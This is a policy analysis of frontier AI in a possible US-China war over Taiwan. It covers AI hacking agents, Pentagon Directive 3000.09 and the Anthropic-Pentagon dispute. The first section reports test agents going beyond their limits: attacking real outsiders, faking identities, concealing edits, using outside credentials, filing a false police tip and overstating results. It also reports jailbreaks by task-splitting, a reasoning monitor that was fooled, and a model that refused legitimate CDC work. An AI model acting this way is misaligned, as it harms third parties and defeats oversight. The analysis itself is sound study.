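AI agents have improved very quickly at cyber operations. In April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, according to Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become the first frontier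 model to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. These were simulations, and a real network may have staff trying to remove the attacker.

States have used agents against real networks too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless and posing as security testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Outsiders could not check those figures. Claude also overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

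China got into American infrastructure without AI agents. In February 2024, US security agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. Its targets included Guam, where the United States has bases it would use in a war over Taiwan. Because the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

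Agents might therefore add less to the opening cyberattacks of a war, which people could prepare years ahead, than to operations in the days after. Both sides would then be searching for intruders and changing passwords, and each would want to regain access to the other's networks faster than the other could remove it. Agents could help because skilled hackers are scarce, and a headquarters with enough computing power could start another thousand agents the same afternoon.

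### The UK test of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models in late July 2026. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Staff had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Staff had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within its limits.

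In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 came from the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

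The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents had been acting outside their limits since July 25, but security staff noticed only on July 28, when they saw unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour. The institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

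Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at the institute by replaying the episode. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

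When asked separately after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But after 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Such an order might be more effective in the original instructions than in a summary, but a military would not want an agent to ignore it 12 percent of the time.

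Mythos 5's arguments that its target was fake were often bad, and all the clearly invalid ones favored continuing. For example, it found a file of instructions for Claude in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think it may come from training that favors finishing the task, though they lacked the data to confirm this. In their replay, the model could answer correctly that an attack was wrong and then carry it out, so an officer who checks an agent by questioning it may not learn how it will act.

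Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in replays where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behavior was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task:

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
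|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool responses were fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

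### Real companies and government websites

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents similar to the UK one, all from its own hacking exercises. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to it. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a widely used public code repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

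Clearer information helped in some of these cases. When the researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 episode with added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, though it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the episode. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

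A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic said the impact was minimal, and it briefed the White House.

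Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been assigned to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

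According to *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Sizov, 2026), OpenAI's agents had also broken into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while looking for information. Sizov adds that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. A military agent would need both of these skills.

Anthropic has also measured how often its models reach beyond a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The weak sandbox made this behavior easier, so the rates in office work are probably lower. But military hacking presents many similar opportunities.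 Much of the work involves using other people's credentials, and whether that is right or wrong depends on whose they are.

### The same behavior in a war

Suppose American commanders order an agent to halt work at a port in Fujian before an invasion fleet finishes loading. The agent fails to break into the port's network directly, so it decides to get in through the company in Singapore that sells the port its scheduling software. Its malicious code then reaches the company's other customers, including a hospital in Fujian and a container terminal in South Korea.

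The commander approved, and the lawyers reviewed, only an attack on a port. The hospital has special protection under the laws of war, and neither Singapore nor South Korea is fighting. The agent could have reached their systems without any hostile aim, by looking for another route through outsiders when the intended one failed, as Mythos 5 did. An error like Opus 4.7's could also lead it to the wrong country, because a Chinese port operator may run terminals abroad under a similar name.

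The victims would have good reason to think the attack was deliberate, because false identities and edited records look like the work of people who planned an operation and wanted to hide it. Washington could explain that the software had exceeded its orders, but only after discovering this itself. Security staff took up to three days to notice the UK incident. Anthropic took two months to find the false police tip, and it didn't find one of its four hacking incidents, from January 2026, until August. A Chinese government with hours to decide might respond to an attack that nobody in Washington had ordered or even noticed. The same could happen in reverse if a Chinese AI agent in Guam moved from a port's computers to a hospital's.

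People have caused this kind of spillover without AI. In 2017 the malware NotPetya, which the White House blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and disrupted hospitals in the United States. An agent that chose its targets one by one could well do less damage than self-spreading malware, but it would do more if it responded to each obstacle by going through another organization's systems.

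Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, spread far beyond Iran but did little harm elsewhere because it checked for particular equipment before acting. A military could limit the harm from an AI agent in a similar way, by letting the agent explore a network but leaving the damage to fixed code with such a check. Engineers can test the check, and it does not depend on the agent's judgment. This would protect a hospital's equipment from the final attack, but the agent could still break into the hospital's network on the way, and the hospital might shut down its computers when it found the intruder.

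### Safeguards, newer models and defense

Both AISI and Anthropic stress that the filters against cyber misuse were off during the test. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. But those filters block hacking, so a military that wanted a hacking agent would have to remove them. In this respect, the test was closer to military use than to ordinary use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 already ships without the filters to organizations that Anthropic invites to use it for defense.

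Other safeguards could stay on. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behavior. A different monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the target was simulated. A military monitor should therefore check where the agent is connecting and give little weight to its explanation. Anthropic also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. That option is not available for an attack, because the agent has to leave its own network to reach the enemy's. Commanders could limit which addresses the agent contacts from their own servers, but they would have much less control over where it connected once inside a Chinese network.

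The stronger counterargument is that newer models have improved. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI's scenarios and the sandbox figures show even larger drops. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic thinks better training explains at least some of the change, but AISI cannot rule out that newer models simply recognize alignment tests more often.

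Even a large, real improvement would leave some risk at wartime scale. If a force ran 1,000 operations and each had a 0.3 percent chance of an attack on an outsider, the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent. The force might also lack the newest model, because certifying a system for a government network can take a year or more. If a war had begun in the autumn of 2026, a headquarters could easily have been running a model from the same generation as Mythos 5.

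Agents also help defenders, which is the strongest argument for fielding them early. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 through a program called Project Glasswing so that selected organizations can find flaws in their software before attackers do. Taiwan could use such agents in peacetime to search its power, hospital and port networks for flaws. The networks' owners can authorize the search, confine the agent to their own systems and restore a backup if it breaks something. If an agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist, an engineer wastes an afternoon.

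That advantage shrinks if defenders let the agent pursue an intruder into other people's networks, where it could make the same mistakes as an attacking agent. The advantage also depends on having people who can install the repairs. A hospital that cannot shut down its old machines for an update will stay vulnerable no matter how many flaws an agent finds in them, and during a blockade it might not be able to get replacements.

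## Whether the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would hold in wartime

Three senior Pentagon officials have to approve certain autonomous weapons before the US military can field them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for this senior review. In a war over Taiwan, the review could delay a drone that hunts ships by itself, but not most uses of frontier models, because it doesn't cover them.

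### Which weapons need senior review

When the Pentagon released the current version of the directive, Horowitz told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system can select its own, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track and steer toward them by itself.

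Officials can find out whether a weapon needs senior review by working through four questions:

1. Does the directive apply? It leaves out cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that isn't a weapon system.
2. Will the weapon only ever work semi-autonomously, or does an earlier approval cover it? Either way, it needs no new review.
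3. Is it a defensive weapon that fires at equipment while an operator supervises? The directive exempts such weapons when they protect bases, crewed ships and aircraft from sudden or massed attacks, or when they protect uncrewed vehicles. Phalanx would normally qualify.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does? If so, it is exempt.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

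The development review covers the weapon's design, which must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keep attacks within a set time and area, and account for risks to bystanders. Developers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, officials look for results, including realistic tests against an enemy who interferes, trained operators, a clear way to switch the weapon off, and a finished legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves. These requirements cover much of what a careful peacetime program would include. The requirement closest to alignment is that testers analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", but there is no test for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

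The Pentagon has said that a human has always been in the loop under the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, disagrees. It reads the directive as requiring a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The directive's text supports this reading, since it does not require a person to approve each attack.

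### Three cases from a war over Taiwan

Suppose American forces launch 50 drones at an invasion fleet and jamming cuts the link halfway there. If an operator has already selected a specific group of ships, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" (the directive's example), the drones are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If they were ordered to attack any landing ship they found, they are autonomous and need both approvals, because a type of ship does not count as a specific group. A drone that can switch between the two modes also needs both approvals, so a weapon like the Hornet, which picks its own target when it loses contact, would need them too.

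It is harder to say whether the drones are semi-autonomous if the chosen flotilla has moved and they have to search for it. For missiles that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker turns on, but it sets no minimum probability. The Taiwan Strait is busy, so the drones might find a different group of ships, including ferries. A program office in a hurry would have a reason to call this search semi-autonomous, because it would then have to document that decision but would not need the three officials' approval.

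If a frontier model in Maven read port records and ranked 80 ferries by how likely they were to be carrying troops, and an officer approved each strike, the model would not go to senior review. If the software isn't a weapon system, the directive does not apply. If it is part of one, it is still semi-autonomous, because the definition allows software to suggest and prioritize targets as long as an operator selects them. The classification does affect testing, because the directive requires realistic tests of semi-autonomous weapons too, and the broader definition that CSIS proposes would make the model subject to those tests. If an officer approved a list of ferries in the morning and the model updated it all day, it would be unclear whether the officer had selected the ferry that a missile hit that evening.

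The directive does not cover a cyber agent ordered to shut down a port in Fujian. The laws of war and other Pentagon rules still apply to the agent, but the directive's requirements for testing, human judgment and an off switch do not.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review | Tests under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm sent after a chosen flotilla | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swarm sent to find any landing ship | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes |
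| Model that ranks targets for approval | Only as part of a weapon system | No | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Cyber agent | No | No | No |

In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The review therefore puts the most checks on autonomous weapons, where these models matter least.

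### The waiver

The Pentagon can skip the review "in cases of urgent military need", which would surely include a war over Taiwan. Any of the four officials who take part in the two approvals may request a waiver, and the deputy secretary of defense decides whether to grant it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver covers only the senior review. The military would still have to test the weapon realistically, train its operators, complete a legal review and design the weapon to allow human judgment. But three officials from outside the program would no longer have to verify that the military had done these things. Most of the people still responsible for the tests would be under pressure to deliver the weapon.

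The defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the law's text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces the current one. If the Pentagon signed a waiver on the ninth day of a war as long as the 38-day Iran campaign, it could lawfully notify Congress after the fighting had ended.

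Leaders could also lower the standard without a waiver. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If a war was going badly, officials could accept an error rate they would reject in peacetime, while still formally conducting the review.

Updates could cause as much trouble as new weapons. If the PLA starts using decoys that fool a swarm, engineers will want to retrain the swarm's software overnight. The directive encourages this by requiring weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. But it also requires two new approvals if the algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved before. It gives no measure of what is substantial, so in the middle of a battle a program office would probably call most changes minor.

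### A review without a public record

The Pentagon first issued its autonomous weapons directive in 2012, and by 2019 no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the review. After the 2023 revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for "any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" three years later.

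The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) said the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The *Defense Primer* (2026) omits that statement and says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed such weapons. The change may reflect a secret program or just a more careful author.

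The lack of known cases could mean that developers keep their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid the review, in which case the review affects what they build. It could also mean that officials have approved weapons in secret or received very few requests. Congress should know more, because the law requires that it receive an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders don't know whether a review takes a week or a year, so they can't tell how often a wartime commander would need a waiver.

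### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review it every year after that. The order is one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets terms for AI suppliers and calls for common testing methods. The updated directive must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy.

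That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is close to alignment. If the new directive turned that requirement into a test that weapons had to pass, it could be stricter than the 2023 version. The directive would be much weaker if officials decided that the senior review was an unnecessary barrier. The memorandum does not mention the review or the waiver.

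The deadline fell on September 3. That week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons instead of relying on definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive. If it has, some of the answers for the swarm and the target-ranking model may have changed.

The 2023 rewrite lengthened the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to advise the reviewers, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. Some critics want modest changes this time too. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is and that the Pentagon should update its terms. For Taiwan, the most useful clarification would be to state how long an operator's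 selection of a target remains valid after the link to the weapon fails.

### Congress and the United Nations

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support systems recommend the targets, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also pointed out that an accident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, which gives an enemy a reason to cause an accident. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA might try to trick a hastily fielded swarm into attacking a Japanese ship. If Tokyo then restricted the use of its bases, the United States would lose far more than the swarm could have gained. Testing the swarm against ordinary jamming would not reveal whether it could be tricked in this way.

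The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defense act, finished on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write the existing review into law and set criteria for testing. Weapons would have to let operators intervene and keep records of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

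Much of the draft comes from a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and for personnel who consistently monitor the weapons. Nobody can monitor a swarm after jamming has cut its link, so Congress would have to say whether it meant to rule out such weapons or only to require monitoring while the link works.

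The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this extension a "big change." It would do more to regulate frontier models than any change to the rules for drones, because it could bring the model that ranks ferries under the directive.

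Neither version was law in late October, when *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was considering safeguards. Lawmakers were still working on the annual defense bill in early December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

The Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, meant to make up for a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. The Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare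 Command*. A single command could collect and learn from the results of every drone trial. It would also be an influential advocate for fielding drones sooner, though under the 2023 directive a field commander could not request a waiver without persuading one of the four officials.

International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, several countries pushed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but delegations remained sharply divided, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). On November 21, governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed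 a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. A war before late 2028 would almost certainly begin before any such rules existed.

### How strong a brake is it?

Human Rights Watch doubts in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon will uphold meaningful safeguards, because the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons in February. That rejection is weak evidence about the review, since a department can reject a supplier's limits and still apply its own. Hegseth's instruction to judge risks "as if we were at war" is a stronger reason to doubt the review would hold, because the deputy secretary who would grant a waiver of it works for him.

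The directive is also only department policy, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not written into law. That power seems broad enough to cover the directive's testing rules, which the ordinary waiver leaves in place. The law requires notifying Congress of waivers "under" the directive, but the Pentagon might argue that this does not include a waiver by the board. The Senate draft would make such a waiver harder by writing the review and its testing criteria into law.

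The rule still has some value even though one person can set it aside. The deputy secretary would have to sign a waiver and give Congress a reason for it, so if the swarm then sank a ferry, investigators would know whom to question. An official who expects to be questioned might insist on a short test of the swarm before signing.

For many weapons, commanders' own interests may matter more than the review, because no captain wants drones nearby that might turn back toward the ship. But a swarm that has lost its link sends back no video, so its operators may never learn that it attacked a ferry and might count the explosion as a hit on a troop carrier. An outside review is most valuable in such cases, because the operators' interest in a weapon that works gives civilians little protection.

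The Pentagon could make a wartime waiver less tempting by completing reviews in peacetime. Officials could approve a swarm now for use in named waters off Taiwan, against certain types of landing ship, with a maximum search time. A commander could then launch it within hours and would need a waiver only to send it beyond those limits.

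## Whether AI companies could limit military use

The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons does not cover most uses of frontier models, but the companies that build the models have their own rules. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its rules, and the Pentagon cut it off as a supplier.

### Three kinds of limit

A developer can write limits into a contract or train a model to refuse certain requests. It can also keep technical control, which lets it filter requests, change the model or switch it off. How well each works depends on whose computers the model runs on.

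The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a special version of Claude that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Once Anthropic hands each version over to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot see what people ask the model, alter the model or shut it down.

| Limit | On the developer's own servers | Claude Gov on military systems |
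|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer can look for violations and close the account | Still binding, but Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the model |
| Trained refusals | Work, though imperfectly | Work the same way until a new version replaces the model |
| Live filters | Can detect and block requests | A monitor scores requests for risk but blocks nothing, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
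| Updates and shut-off | The developer can change or withdraw the model | Anthropic controls only what goes into the next version |

Trained refusals survive best because they are part of the model, but they are a poor way to keep a person in charge of an attack. A model asked to rank 80 ferries cannot determine whether an officer will check the list or software will send it straight to a swarm of drones. Users can also get around refusals by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, as hackers whom Anthropic linked to China did.

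Refusals can block legitimate work too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Taiwan's forces could have the same problem if they relied on a commercial service during a war, and the supplier could also cut them off.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its terms for other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all of the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use"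 language.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but said that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on grounds of values and law, arguing that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

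A Pentagon spokesman replied that the military did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Ford (2026), in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time to request any exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the proposal was unworkable for a crew facing incoming missiles.

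On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any business with the company. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the next day.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth issued the formal designation under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

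In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely, and argued instead that it might hide flaws in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

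On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the company's motives did not matter. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". Katsas also feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

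Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering deliberate deception but not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's concern about refusals is reasonable, because a commander cannot rely on a model that stops helping halfway through an operation, whatever the reason. Testers can find many such refusals beforehand by giving the model realistic tasks, but they cannot anticipate every request in a war. The majority's concern about unpredictability is a weaker reason for excluding one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the same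 is true of every frontier model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. Even a complete victory would not entitle Anthropic to keep both its limits and its military contracts, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

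### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival. Such a layer could limit use more effectively than a contract term, because OpenAI's contract allows access only through the cloud, where filters can keep running. But OpenAI would need to control the filters and see what they catch, and Anthropic can do neither with Claude Gov's monitor.

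The seven companies that agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks probably also accepted "any lawful use". Under that clause, only the law limits how the military can use a model. The laws of war still protect civilians. But the government could waive or loosen its own rules, such as Directive 3000.09, during a war without asking the supplier, unless the contract locked in the rules in force at signing.

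President Trump's June memorandum told the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points to another protection, quickly bringing in several competing suppliers so that the military does not depend on any one.

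The rule against unapproved changes is sensible, because even a well-meant correction needs testing, but it could delay urgent repairs. Suppose a developer discovers that a cyber agent it hosts for the military sometimes breaks into bystanders' networks, as Mythos 5 tried to do in the UK test. The developer would need approval to fix the agent, and a headquarters that was getting good results from it might put off the change.

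A company with a much better model still has some bargaining power. The memorandum allows a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency uses, according to Breaking Defense.

### What would be left in a war over Taiwan

Even if Anthropic had won the argument, its two limits would have covered only a small part of what American forces might do with AI in a war over Taiwan. The limits would have ruled out using Claude to run a swarm that chooses which ships to attack, but not to rank ferries as targets for an officer to approve in 45 seconds each, or to break into the computers of a port in Fujian. A frontier model is also more likely to be used for these last two tasks than to run a swarm.

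A supplier that objected after the war began could not withdraw a model already running on classified computers. It could refuse to provide the next version, but that would matter little in a war of a few weeks. In a blockade that lasted months, the PLA might learn to exploit the old model's mistakes, so a refusal to replace it would matter more. The Pentagon could then switch suppliers, though the six months it was given to phase out Claude suggest that switching is slow.

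The government could also try to compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other work. The government could use it to order more computing capacity or more access to an existing model. It is much less clear whether the act could force engineers to retrain a model to remove its refusals. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but did not do so, so the courts did not have to decide the question.

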